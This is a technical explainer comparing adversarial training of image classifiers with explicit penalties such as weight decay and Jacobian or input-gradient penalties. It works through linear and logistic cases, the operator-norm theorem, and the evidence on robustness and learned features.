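# What adversarial training changes in a network's representations, and whether explicit penalties do the same

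## Adversarial training, explicit penalties and learned representations

Adversarial training makes neural networks resistant to small input changes chosen to cause errors. It alters each training example in the way that most increases the network's error, then trains the network on the result. Most of the research concerns image classifiers. The method takes several times as much computation as ordinary training, and it changes what the network's inner layers respond to in an image as well as the error rate under attack. Explicit penalties aim at the same resistance with less computation. They add a term to the training loss that keeps some quantity small, such as the weights or the slope of the loss, and they need no search for harmful inputs. Researchers have compared the two approaches since 2014, and the evidence on whether they produce the same networks is still mixed.

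A classifier takes the pixel values of an image as a vector x and returns one score, called a logit, per class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, and the classifier picks the class with the highest probability. Training lowers a loss L(θ, x, y), which is large when the network with parameters θ gives the true class y a low probability. Each training step computes the gradient of the loss with respect to θ, which is the list of slopes along each parameter, and changes θ slightly to lower the loss. An attacker can compute the gradient with respect to x in the same way, which gives a slope for every pixel, and use it to change the image so that the loss rises.

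### Adversarial examples

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, did this to GoogLeNet, a network that classifies photographs. They took a picture of a panda and moved every pixel value by 0.007, up or down, whichever raised the loss. That is about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, and nobody can see it. GoogLeNet classified the new picture as a gibbon. The perturbation was

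δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)),

a recipe they named the fast gradient sign method. Here ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make, and it means something only together with a norm. Under the max norm (L∞) it caps the change to each single pixel, often as a fraction such as 4/255. Under the Euclidean norm (L2) it caps the length of the whole vector δ, so that a large change to a few pixels uses up the same allowance as a faint change to all of them.

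### The min-max objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a single optimisation problem:

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where E is the average over the data. The formula reads most easily from the inside. For a fixed network, the inner maximum is the worst loss that any perturbation within the budget can cause, so solving it means attacking the network. The outer minimum looks for parameters at which even that worst loss is low.

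In a deep network the inner maximum has no formula, since the loss has many separate peaks around each image. Projected gradient descent (PGD) approximates it:

1. Start from a random point within the budget around x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input at the current point.
3. Move each pixel by a small fixed step in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. Wherever a pixel now differs from its original value by more than ε, set it back to the limit. This is the projection.
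5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.

Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes, using attacks of seven steps. Each step had a size of 2 on the usual pixel scale of 0 to 255, and the attack could change a pixel by at most 8 in either direction. Seven steps can move a pixel 14 units, most of the way across this 16-unit range.

The outer update then treats the perturbed image as ordinary training data. It holds δ fixed, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to θ at x + δ, and takes one step downhill. This needs justification because the worst perturbation changes with θ. Danskin's theorem justifies the step if the loss is continuously differentiable and δ is a true maximiser. Neither condition holds here, because common network components make the loss non-differentiable at some points and PGD returns only an approximate maximum.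 Mądry and colleagues acknowledge this and rely instead on their observation that the adversarial loss fell steadily in training. With these settings, each update of the weights takes seven extra gradient computations.

### Robust accuracy and gradient masking

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. Ideally, it would be measured against the worst perturbation within that budget, but *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) points out that existing attacks do not reliably find it. Because an attack can fail on an image that another perturbation would cause the network to misclassify, measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true figure for those test images, and a weak attack makes that bound loose.

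Gradient masking is the usual cause of accidental overestimates of robustness. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) describes a network as masking its gradients if the local gradient does not usefully line up with the direction of the nearest adversarial examples. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) gives a simple example, in which all the logits of a classifier are multiplied by a large constant. The ranking of the classes stays the same, so every adversarial example still works. But the softmax probabilities are now so close to 0 and 1 that the gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss rounds to zero, so PGD has no gradient to follow and measured robustness goes up.

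Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to catch such failures. It combines four attacks, none of which needs tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using the cross-entropy loss and the other a loss that doesn't change when the logits are rescaled. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the class. The fourth, Square Attack, is a random search that queries the network's outputs and uses no gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. Croce and Hein offered AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack. They tried it on more than 50 published models, and it cut the robust accuracy of 13 of them by over 10%.

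There are also warning signs. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, list five:

- one-step attacks do better than iterative ones;
- attacks without access to the gradients do better than attacks with it;
- an unlimited budget does not bring the attack to 100% success;
- random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss;
- a larger budget does not raise the success rate.

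Any of these is a reason for suspicion, but their absence proves little. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) presents a counterexample to using the list as a sufficient test.

This matters especially for penalties, because several of them shrink gradients by design. Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, use a short bound to show why small gradients alone do not guarantee robustness. If the correct class's logit exceeds the next highest by g, and this gap has Lipschitz constant K, meaning it can change by at most K per unit of perturbation, then no perturbation smaller than g/K can cause an error. Dividing all the logits by ten divides both g and K by ten, so the gradients shrink but the guarantee, g/K, stays the same.

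### Explicit penalties, by what they act on

The penalties in the literature act on the parameters, single layers, the map from input to output, or the curvature of that map. In the table, λ is the penalty's strength and Wₗ is the weight matrix of layer l. J(x) is the Jacobian (the matrix of derivatives of every logit with respect to every pixel), and H(x) is the input Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels).

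| Penalty | Acts on | Term added to the loss | Depends on the data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | parameters | (λ/2) · sum of all squared weights | no |
| Spectral-norm penalty | layers | (λ/2) · Σₗ σ(Wₗ)² | no |
| Jacobian penalty | slopes of the logits | (λ/2) · average of the sum of squared entries of J(x) | yes, on the inputs |
| Input-gradient penalty | slope of the loss | (λ/2) · average of ‖∇ₓL(θ, x, y)‖² | yes, on inputs and labels |
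| Curvature penalty | change of the slope | λ · average of ‖H(x)z‖, for a chosen direction z | yes, on inputs and labels |

The spectral norm σ(W) is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. Yoshida and Miyato (2017), in *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning*, compare a penalty on this norm with weight decay, using the singular values of W, which are its stretch factors along its principal directions. The sum of squared weights equals the sum of squared singular values, so weight decay shrinks a layer in every direction and may destroy information about the input. The spectral-norm penalty acts only on the largest singular value. It is connected to robustness because the layers' spectral norms limit how much a small perturbation can grow. If the activation functions are rectifiers, which set negative values to zero and so never stretch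 anything, the whole network stretches a small perturbation of any input by at most σ(W₁) · σ(W₂) · … · σ(W_L), where L is here the number of layers.

The weakness of that guarantee is that it covers all inputs, including those far from any real image. Ten layers with a spectral norm of 2 give a bound of 1,024, whatever the network does near real images. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) describes an ideal robust classifier that is flat around the images of each class and steep in the empty space between classes. A data-independent bound includes the steep regions even though no images lie there, while penalties that use the data measure slopes only at the training images.

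For the cross-entropy loss, the input gradient ∇ₓL is a weighted sum of the rows of the Jacobian J(x). The weight on each wrong class is its predicted probability, and the weight on the true class is its probability minus one. An input-gradient penalty can therefore fall either because the logits become less sensitive to the pixels or because the network becomes so confident in the true class that all the weights approach zero. Only the first change puts the image further from an error. Greater confidence alone doesn't reduce a Jacobian penalty, but this penalty suppresses every entry of the matrix. *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness* (2019) contrasts it with a penalty on only the correct label's row.

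The norm in the input-gradient penalty should be the dual of the one that limits the attack. This is the L1 norm (the sum of absolute values) if the attack has a per-pixel budget, and the Euclidean norm if it has a Euclidean one. Training with the penalty requires "double backpropagation", with one pass to compute the gradient with respect to the pixels and another to find how the size of that gradient depends on the weights. Finlay and Oberman replace this with a finite difference, the change in loss over a short step along the gradient. An exact Jacobian penalty needs one backward pass per class, or a thousand for ImageNet. Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, estimate it from random combinations of the logits, often only one per image, and *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) still relies on estimates with random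 vectors. Roth and colleagues penalise the spectral norm of J(x) instead of all its entries. This requires searching for the most harmful direction at each image, which takes as much computation as PGD and makes the penalty little different in practice from adversarial training.

Curvature matters because the slope at the clean image is a good guide only in the region where it stays roughly constant. *Input Hessian Regularization of Neural Networks* (2020) derives a robustness guarantee from the operator norm (the largest stretch factor) of the Hessian H(x) in a ball around the input. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so the full Hessian has more than nine million entries. *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (2018) avoids computing it by penalising ‖H(x)z‖ along one fixed direction z per image.

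### The linear case

For a linear classifier nobody has to search for the worst perturbation. Let the label y be +1 or −1 and let the score be w·x + b, with the sign of the score as the decision. The margin m = y(w·x + b) is positive when the classifier is right. Now add a perturbation δ that changes no pixel by more than ε. The margin changes by y(w·δ), which is a sum of one term y·wᵢ·δᵢ per pixel. Each term can fall to −ε|wᵢ| and no lower, and it reaches that value at δᵢ = −ε·y·sign(wᵢ). The pixels do not interfere with one another, so all the terms can reach their minimum at once, and the worst margin is

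m − ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … ) = m − ε‖w‖₁.

This is exact as long as the change pushes no pixel outside its allowed range. It also explains how invisible changes add up. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so with weights of average size 0.01 and a budget of 0.007 per value, the margin drops by about 10.5. Under a Euclidean budget, the same argument gives a drop of ε‖w‖₂.

Logistic regression trains such a classifier with the loss log(1 + exp(−m)), that is, softplus(−m). The inner maximum of the min-max objective is then

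softplus(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b)),

and adversarial training has turned into ordinary training with a norm in the loss. (The version that Goodfellow and colleagues printed multiplies ε‖w‖₁ by y, which is right only for examples with y = +1.)

An ordinary L1 penalty, softplus(−m) + λ‖w‖₁, pushes the weights toward zero with the same force throughout training. *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018) describes the norm in the adversarial loss as "trapped" inside the softplus. Differentiating that loss shows that each example pushes the weights toward zero with a force of ε times s, where s is the logistic function of ε‖w‖₁ − m. When the worst perturbation makes an example badly wrong, s is close to 1, and the effect is nearly the same as adding ε‖w‖₁ to the loss. An example exactly on the boundary under attack has s = 0.5. Once the worst-case margin reaches 5, s is below 0.01 and the force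 is almost zero. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that L1 weight decay is the more pessimistic of the two, because it keeps penalizing the weights even when the margins are good.

With a single linear score, the weight matrix and the Jacobian are both w, so weight decay, the spectral-norm penalty and the Jacobian penalty all equal (λ/2)‖w‖₂². Hoffman and colleagues note that the Jacobian penalty is equivalent to weight decay for linear models but not for nonlinear ones. The input-gradient penalty keeps a factor that shrinks as the margin grows, much as the adversarial loss does, and in this respect it is the penalty most similar to adversarial training.

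### Representations

A deep network is a chain of layers, each computing its output from the outputs of earlier ones. The representation of an image is the list of activations the network computes for it, usually those of the last hidden layer, which a final linear map turns into logits. A feature is a pattern in the input that an activation, or a combination of activations, responds to. Shuffling the hidden units reorders the list but doesn't change the features, so comparing two representations takes more than comparing their raw numbers.

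Two networks can be equally accurate and equally smooth but compute different features. Suppose each image has a mark on the left and a mark on the right, equally visible and equally reliable as signs of the class. One network reads the left mark, and another applies the same weights to the right one. They have the same accuracy, weight norms, slopes and curvature, and the same worst-case loss under a per-pixel budget. All the penalties in the table are also equal, provided the directions z mirror each other too. Yet the first network's representation contains no information about the right mark, so anyone who reuses it for a task that depends on that mark will fail. More generally, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues point out that more than one classifier may fit the training data and do well on new data, each using different information. A norm limits how strongly the output responds to the input,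 but not which features it responds to. A separate measurement is therefore needed to tell whether two networks with the same robust accuracy have different representations.

In the linear case, adversarial training and training with the norm inside the loss are the same problem, so they have the same solutions and learn the same features. This reasoning does not carry over to deep networks, where the worst perturbation differs from image to image, the slope can change within the perturbation budget, and many arrangements of hidden layers satisfy the same limit on the slope. Roth and colleagues prove an equivalence for deep networks, but for a version of adversarial training whose loss is a distance between clean and perturbed logits. Does adversarial training give deep networks any robustness or features of the representation that a penalty does not?

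## Stating the claim so that an experiment can test it

Someone who doubts that a penalty can replace adversarial training may be making any of three claims: that adversarial training changes a network's features, that the change is more than added smoothness, or that no explicit penalty produces it. A result can refute one of these claims without refuting the others, so an experimenter has to choose which one to test before training any networks.

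### Three claims and their refutations

The claim that adversarial training changes features is a comparison with ordinary training on the same data and architecture. Two ordinary runs with different random starting weights already give somewhat different representations, so the claim fails on a given measure of features if adversarially trained networks differ from ordinary ones no more than ordinary ones differ from each other. A null result on one measure is weak evidence about another, because two networks may rely on shape to the same degree but differ in how well their features serve a new task.

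To test the claim that adversarial training changes more than smoothness, an experimenter can compare adversarially trained networks with networks that another method has made equally smooth, meaning that they respond equally weakly to small input changes. The networks must also have equal clean accuracy. The claim holds if their features differ and fails if they are the same. The result may depend on how smoothness is defined. In *Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss*, Finlay, Oberman and Abbasi (2018) interpret adversarial training as total variation regularisation, which penalises the average size of the loss gradient. They interpret a worst-case variant as Lipschitz regularisation, which penalises the maximum size. Two networks can have the same average gradient size while one has a maximum ten times higher. If an experimenter matches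 networks only on the average and finds different features, the difference in the maximum could be responsible.

The claim that no explicit penalty produces the change is false if even one penalty, at one strength, gives networks the same features as adversarial training does. No number of failed penalties can prove the claim, because there is always another penalty or strength to try. Experiments can support a narrower claim, for instance that weight decay fails at every strength that leaves the network usefully accurate. The definition of "explicit" must also exclude penalties that search for a worst-case input. Otherwise the claim is false, because the adversarial loss equals the clean loss plus the extra loss that the worst perturbation causes, and that extra loss can be called a penalty.

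### Why smoothness and features are not alternatives

A penalty on input sensitivity changes a network's features as well as smoothing it, so smoothing and feature change are not mutually exclusive explanations of how adversarial training works.

In the earlier image, the left and right marks were equally visible and equally reliable, so no penalty on sensitivity could favor one over the other. Now suppose the right mark is ten times fainter, so that the class shifts the image by 1 along the left mark's pattern, up or down, but by only 0.1 along the right mark's. To reach a margin of 2, a linear classifier needs a weight of 2 if it uses only the left mark and a weight of 20 if it uses only the right, so the slope is ten times steeper for the faint mark. If the classifier can use both, the flattest solution with a margin of 2 gets 99% of its margin from the left mark, so penalizing slopes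 also determines which feature the classifier mainly uses. Adversarial training with a Euclidean budget of 0.5 also pushes the classifier toward the left mark, since the attack can reverse the faint one.

Researchers used gradient penalties to shape features before adversarial training existed in its present form. Rifai and colleagues proposed the contractive auto-encoder in 2011, and both Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, and Finlay and Oberman cite it. An auto-encoder compresses its input into a code and reconstructs the input from it. The contractive version penalises the slope of the code with respect to the input, so that small input changes barely affect the features.

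If an input-gradient penalty produced the same features as adversarial training, that result would refute the claim that no penalty can. It would not show that robustness comes from smoothness rather than features, because the penalty would have changed both. An experiment can answer the narrower question of whether two networks' features still differ when the networks are equal on a specified measure of sensitivity.

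### The first-order link

There is a good reason to expect an input-gradient penalty to behave like adversarial training. Write g for the input gradient ∇ₓL(θ, x, y). For a small perturbation δ, the loss changes by about g·δ. This is linear in δ, so the worst case follows as it did for the linear classifier, with g in place of w: the loss rises by ε‖g‖∗, where ‖·‖∗ is the dual of the norm that limits the attack. This gives

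max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) = L(θ, x, y) + ε‖g‖∗ + R(x, ε).

R is the remainder that makes the equation exact. *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training Estimator under ℓ∞-Perturbation* (2024) gives the same expansion averaged over the data, with a remainder that shrinks faster than ε as ε goes to zero. When the budget ε is small enough, adversarial training therefore nearly minimises the clean loss plus a gradient penalty of weight ε. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues derive a weight of ε/2 for the version in which half of the loss comes from clean images and half from perturbed ones.

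The penalty here is the norm itself, but many implementations penalise its square. Finlay and Oberman derive the square by letting the attacker choose a perturbation δ of any size and subtracting ‖δ‖²/(2c) from the attacker's objective. If the loss is close to linear, the best perturbation has length c‖g‖∗ and yields a net gain of (c/2)‖g‖∗². The squared penalty thus corresponds to an attacker who makes larger perturbations where the loss is steeper. Doubling ‖g‖∗ for an image quadruples its contribution to the squared penalty but only doubles its contribution to the unsquared one.

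How far the link holds at a realistic budget depends on R, which can be large for several reasons. Finlay and Oberman bound it from above by the largest error that a linear approximation makes over all images and all perturbations within the budget. For a smooth loss, their bound grows with the curvature and with the square of ε, so doubling the budget can quadruple it. In a network of rectifiers, the slope of the logits changes abruptly at certain boundaries in the input space. The loss can therefore be almost flat at an image and rise steeply just past a boundary, so a small gradient at the image does not guarantee that the loss stays low under perturbation. The softmax and the logarithm also make the loss nonlinear, even where the logits are linear.

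Simon-Gabriel and colleagues warn that higher-order terms may dominate for perturbations of finite size. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, the first-order term accounted for most of the damage, but the attacks changed each pixel by at most 0.5% of its range, about a sixth of the usual 8/255.

Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, looked for the point at which a local description fails. They worked on the MNIST handwritten digits with a penalty that needs neither a search nor input gradients. At each layer, the penalty takes the correction that the rectifiers make to the activations and carries it through the remaining layers without their rectifiers. This produces a shift in the logits, and the penalty is large if that shift would change the predicted class. The construction describes the network only very close to the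 image.

Networks trained this way were as robust as networks trained with three-step PGD against perturbations of up to 2% of the image's Euclidean norm, and as robust as those trained with 40-step PGD up to 1.2%. They were less robust at larger budgets, which Johnson and Rim attribute to perturbations leaving the linear region. That is plausible, but the penalty also ignores the true label, which may explain part of the gap. Matching PGD training at such small budgets is also an easy test, since their ordinary network still had 88.40% accuracy under AutoAttack at 7.5%.

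### A logistic unit with margin 2

The remainder can become large even when the score is exactly linear, as in a single logistic unit. From the linear case, the unit's exact adversarial loss is log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖ − m)), where m is the clean margin and ‖w‖ is the dual norm of the weights. Let p = 1/(1 + exp(m)) be the probability that the unit gives to the wrong class. The gradient of the loss has norm p‖w‖, so the first-order value is log(1 + exp(−m)) + p·ε‖w‖. At a margin of 2, the clean loss is 0.127 and p is 0.119.

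| Clean margin m | ε‖w‖ | Margin under attack | Exact adversarial loss | First-order value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.201 | 0.187 |
| 2 | 4 | −2 | 2.127 | 0.604 |
| 4 | 8 | −4 | 4.018 | 0.162 |

With ε‖w‖ = 0.5, the penalty accounts for 80% of the rise in loss. With ε‖w‖ = 4, the loss rises by 2.000 and the penalty accounts for 0.477 of that, less than a quarter. The first-order estimate of the loss is then 0.604. This is below log 2, or 0.693, which is the loss of an example on the decision boundary, so the estimate corresponds to a correctly classified example even though the attack has caused an error.

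The penalty is inaccurate because it uses the slope at the clean image for the whole distance. As the attack lowers the margin from 2 to −2, the slope of the loss with respect to the margin rises from 0.119 to 0.881. The more confident the unit is at the start, the smaller p is and the more the penalty understates the risk. This hardly matters at a small budget, because a confidently classified example is safe, but at a large budget the attack can overcome the margin while the penalty is still close to zero.

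The unit in the last row of the table has twice the weights and bias of the unit in the row above, so its decisions and adversarial examples are the same. The exact adversarial loss nearly doubles, to 4.018, while the first-order value falls from 0.604 to 0.162. On such an example, training with the penalty can lower its objective by making the network more confident, while the loss under attack rises.

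For a logistic unit, the first-order value is always too low, because the loss is a convex function of the input. A deep network's loss is not convex in the input, so the first-order value can be too low or too high.

### The operator-norm theorem

Roth and colleagues get rid of the remainder by changing the attack's loss and restricting its budget. Let f(x) be the list of logits. Their version of adversarial training minimises

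L(θ, x, y) + λ · max over ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε of ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖_q,

where each of the two norms may be the L1, the Euclidean or the max norm. The attacker tries to move the logits as far as possible, in any direction, and the true label plays no part in the attack.

A ReLU network divides the input space into regions. Within one region the same hidden units are active, and the logits are a linear function of the pixels plus a constant. If every perturbation δ within the budget ε keeps the input in the same region as x, then f(x + δ) − f(x) equals J(x)δ, where J(x) is the Jacobian, and the largest possible norm of this change is ε‖J(x)‖_{p,q}. The operator norm ‖J(x)‖_{p,q} is the largest factor by which J(x) can stretch a perturbation, with one norm measuring the perturbation and the other measuring the change in the logits. If both norms are Euclidean, it is the spectral norm of J(x). In this case,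 where perturbations stay within the region, the adversarial objective exactly equals the clean loss plus λε times the operator norm.

Most of Roth and colleagues' proof shows that PGD takes the same steps as the power method when PGD's step size goes to infinity. The power method finds the direction that a matrix stretches most by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the matrix, then by its transpose, and rescaling the result. The steps match because each PGD update then jumps to the edge of the perturbation budget along the current gradient, and the previous position no longer matters. Assuming an infinite step size seems harmless, since robustness levelled off in their tests as the step size grew.

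The assumption that perturbations stay within a single region is stronger. Roth and colleagues measured how far the last hidden layer departs from its linear approximation as the perturbation grows. For perturbations up to the size allowed in training, the layer stayed nearly linear after adversarial training or training with their penalty, but not after ordinary training. The approximation is therefore good for networks that one of the two methods has already made robust, but this does not show that the methods stay equivalent throughout training.

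Where the assumptions hold, the two objectives are the same function of the weights, so they have the same solutions and therefore the same features. Whether this refutes the claim that no explicit penalty can match the effect of adversarial training depends on whether Roth and colleagues' penalty counts as explicit. It may not, because it requires a search for the most harmful direction at each image, using ten rounds of the power method. Roth and colleagues prefer a variant that moves the image along this direction and penalises the squared change in the logits. Their reported settings include a step of 1.75, the same as the budget in adversarial training.

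The theorem does not cover adversarial training with the cross-entropy loss, which is the usual kind. One obstacle appeared in the logistic unit, whose score was linear everywhere but whose remainder still reached 1.523. Another is that an attack on the cross-entropy pushes the logits along the predicted probabilities minus the true label, whereas the norm loss counts a change in any direction. If a perturbation adds the same amount to every logit, the norm loss can be large, but the probabilities and the cross-entropy don't change. Extending the theorem would require showing that the direction the network stretches most is also the one that raises the cross-entropy most. Roth and colleagues did not prove this, but they have evidence for it. In their trained networks, attack perturbations lined up strongly with the directions of greatest stretch, though less so as the perturbations grew.

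Roth and colleagues used cross-entropy for their adversarially trained networks, so their experiments test the correspondence outside the theorem's assumptions. On CIFAR-10, they tuned each penalty until the network's clean accuracy roughly matched that of adversarial training. A seven-layer network reached 93.5% clean accuracy with ordinary training, 83.6% with adversarial training under a Euclidean budget and 84.6% with the penalty on the spectral norm of J(x). The adversarially trained and penalised networks were equally robust to ten-step PGD across a range of budgets. A larger network gave the same result, and they report that more attack steps did not change their conclusions. This is decent evidence of equal robustness, though it relies on gradient-based attacks.

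There is much less evidence about features. The experiments compared how strongly the last hidden layer responds to perturbations, how linear it is and how stable its set of active units is. None of these measurements shows which image patterns the layer responds to. The penalised networks also started from an ordinary trained network, so they may have kept features that training from scratch with the penalty would not have produced.

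Roth and colleagues also conclude that an input-gradient penalty cannot protect sufficiently against iterative attacks, because a single gradient is usually a poor estimate of the direction of greatest stretch. They did not train a network with such a penalty. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that, at small budgets, gradient penalties and seven-step adversarial training gave nearly the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability, which counts against the prediction.

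The penalty in the theorem measures slopes only at the training images, so it should have little effect far from them. Roth and colleagues checked this by adding noise to inputs and counting how many hidden units stayed active. Both adversarial training and their penalty enlarged the linear regions around test images, but neither had any effect around random points in the input space.

The theorem does not support a penalty on the layers' spectral norms, which ignores the data. As Johnson and Rim point out, the product of these norms equals the norm of J(x) only if the directions of greatest stretch in successive layers line up, which they generally don't. Suppose one layer multiplies its first input by 10 and its second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has a spectral norm of 10, so the product bound is 100, but together they don't stretch the input at all. A network can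 thus have large layer norms and a small Jacobian at every image, and a penalty on the layers would change it without making it more robust. In the experiments of Roth and colleagues, the layer penalty lowered clean accuracy from 93.5% to 81.5%, left the singular values of the Jacobian almost the same as after ordinary training, and added little robustness.

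## Why weight decay and layer-norm penalties do not make deep networks robust

Of the candidates for replacing adversarial training, penalties on the weights require the least computation. Weight decay adds almost none, and most networks already use some. In a linear classifier, a weight penalty with the right norm can give the same protection as adversarial training. This equivalence does not hold in a deep network, because the size of the weights is a poor measure of how strongly the output responds to the input.

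### One strong coordinate and a hundred weak ones

Suppose each input has 101 coordinates. The first equals the label y, which is +1 or −1, and each of the other hundred equals 0.1y. Every example is therefore y times the same vector v = (1, 0.1, …, 0.1). An attacker may change each coordinate by at most 0.2, which is enough to flip the sign of any of the hundred weak coordinates but not of the strong first one.

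Train a logistic classifier without a bias on these examples, with weight decay. The weights always come out as w = c·v for some positive number c. Any part of w perpendicular to v would add to the sum of squared weights without adding to the margin, so the best solution has none. The strength λ of the penalty affects only c. The clean margin is c(1 + 100 · 0.1 · 0.1) = 2c, half from the strong coordinate and half from the weak ones together. Under attack the strong coordinate still contributes c(1 − 0.2) = 0.8c. Each weak one contributes 0.1c(0.1 − 0.2) = −0.01c, which makes −1.0c for all hundred. The attacked margin is

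0.8c − 1.0c = −0.2c.

This is negative for every c. The classifier gets every clean example right and every attacked example wrong, however strong the weight decay. Ordinary training from zero weights also ends up with a multiple of v, because each gradient step is a multiple of v. Weight decay therefore does not change which coordinates the classifier uses.

An L1 penalty is proportional to the sum of the absolute weights. A unit of margin adds 1 to this sum if it comes from the strong coordinate and 10 if it comes from the weak ones, so the solution uses only the strong coordinate. The attacked margin is then 80% of the clean margin, and the classifier is still correct under attack. If λ is above 0.5, however, the penalty sets all the weights to zero. Adversarial training also selects the strong coordinate, because a unit of positive weight on a weak coordinate changes the worst-case margin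 by 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1.

The L1 penalty succeeds here because the L1 norm is dual to the L∞ norm, which limits how much the attacker can change each coordinate. The ranking of the two classifiers reverses under other budgets. The table shows each classifier's worst margin under each budget, with both classifiers scaled to a clean margin of 1.

| Training | Each coordinate changes by up to 0.2 | Whole change has Euclidean length up to 1.2 | One coordinate changes by up to 1.2 |
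|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | −0.10 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| L1 penalty | 0.80 | −0.20 | −0.20 |

### The case for weight decay

In *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018), Galloway, Tanay and Taylor argued that weight decay is the sounder method. They began with logistic regression on handwritten 3s and 7s from MNIST. Goodfellow and colleagues had reported that an undefended classifier of this kind misclassified 1.6% of clean images and 99% of images perturbed by the fast gradient sign method with a budget of 0.25 of the pixel range. This attack is the exact worst case for a linear classifier, so no other attack within the same budget could raise the error further.

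Galloway and colleagues set the initial weights to the difference between the average 3 and the average 7, then trained with weight decay. Error was 4% on clean images and 59% under attack. They also trained from random weights with a much stronger penalty (λ = 3.25). Clean error stayed at about 4%, and error under attack was 64% with weight decay and 43% with an L1 penalty. The linear example also predicts that L1 will do better than weight decay. Adversarial training at the same budget did better than either penalty, with 4% error on clean images and 29% under attack.

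A different attack sets a few pixels to full brightness where the adversarially trained classifier has its most extreme weights. Changing about twenty pixels was enough to reduce that classifier's accuracy to the level of guessing. The classifier with weight decay lost accuracy slowly under both attacks. These results correspond to the last column of the table. Training against small changes to all inputs concentrates the weights on a few of them, which makes the classifier vulnerable to large changes in those few.

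In the theoretical argument, the margin is written as ‖w‖ · y·d(x), where d(x) is the signed Euclidean distance from x to the decision boundary. Under a Euclidean budget, adversarial training replaces y·d(x) with y·d(x) − ε, which shifts all the data toward the wrong side of the boundary. Weight decay controls ‖w‖ and so changes the scale of the loss. If ‖w‖ is large, only examples near the boundary or on the wrong side of it contribute. If ‖w‖ is very small, the loss is almost linear over the whole dataset and every example has equal influence, so the weights approach the difference between the class means. Weight decay can therefore rotate the boundary on real data, where examples point in different directions, although it could not do so in the hundred-coordinate example.

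Galloway and colleagues add that too large a shift destroys training. If ε exceeds an example's distance from a good boundary, the perturbed example truly belongs to the other class, and their linear classifier failed to train at a budget of 0.5. Too much weight decay only causes underfitting. Both points are fair for a linear classifier and for someone who does not know which attack to expect. They don't favor weight decay in the usual test, where the experimenter fixes the budget in advance.

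### Why the size of the weights means little in a deep network

Halving the input to a rectifier halves its output. Halving all the weights in a ten-layer rectifier network without biases therefore shrinks the logits by a factor of 2¹⁰ = 1,024, because each layer halves the signal once more. Rescaling the logits leaves every decision boundary in place, so every adversarial example remains. The sum of squared weights falls by three quarters and the Lipschitz constant by a factor of 1,024, but the network is no more robust. The same holds for a network with biases if the biases of layer l are divided by 2ˡ.

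The weight norms can also change without changing the output. Multiplying one layer's weights by ten and dividing the next layer's by ten changes the sum of squared weights, but the network still computes the same function. The size of the weights therefore depends partly on how the function is parameterized.

Weight decay still affects training, because smaller logits make the softmax probabilities less extreme. Correctly classified images then keep contributing to the loss, whereas in a confident network they would contribute almost nothing. Galloway and colleagues class weight decay with methods such as logit squeezing, which penalises large logits directly. Any effect on robustness has to come from the different solution that training reaches under this altered loss, not from the small weights themselves.

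Batch normalisation weakens the link further. This common component takes each hidden unit's values over a batch of images, subtracts their mean, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned gain and shift. If the weights feeding the unit grow tenfold, so does the standard deviation, and dividing by it cancels the growth. The size of those weights therefore has almost no effect on the output. The small remaining effect comes from a tiny constant added to prevent division by zero.

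Weight decay does affect the speed of learning. If the weights in a normalised layer are ten times larger, their gradient is ten times smaller, so a step at the same learning rate changes them by a hundredth as much in proportion to their size. Weight decay keeps the weights small, which keeps the steps effectively large. *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability* (2019) identifies this increase in the effective learning rate as one of the ways weight decay acts. It adds that networks usually leave the last layer unnormalised, so weight decay still affects the scale of the loss there, though more weakly. A penalty on layer norms has a further problem, because it covers only the weight matrix, while how far a normalised layer stretches its input also depends on the learned gain and the standard deviation.

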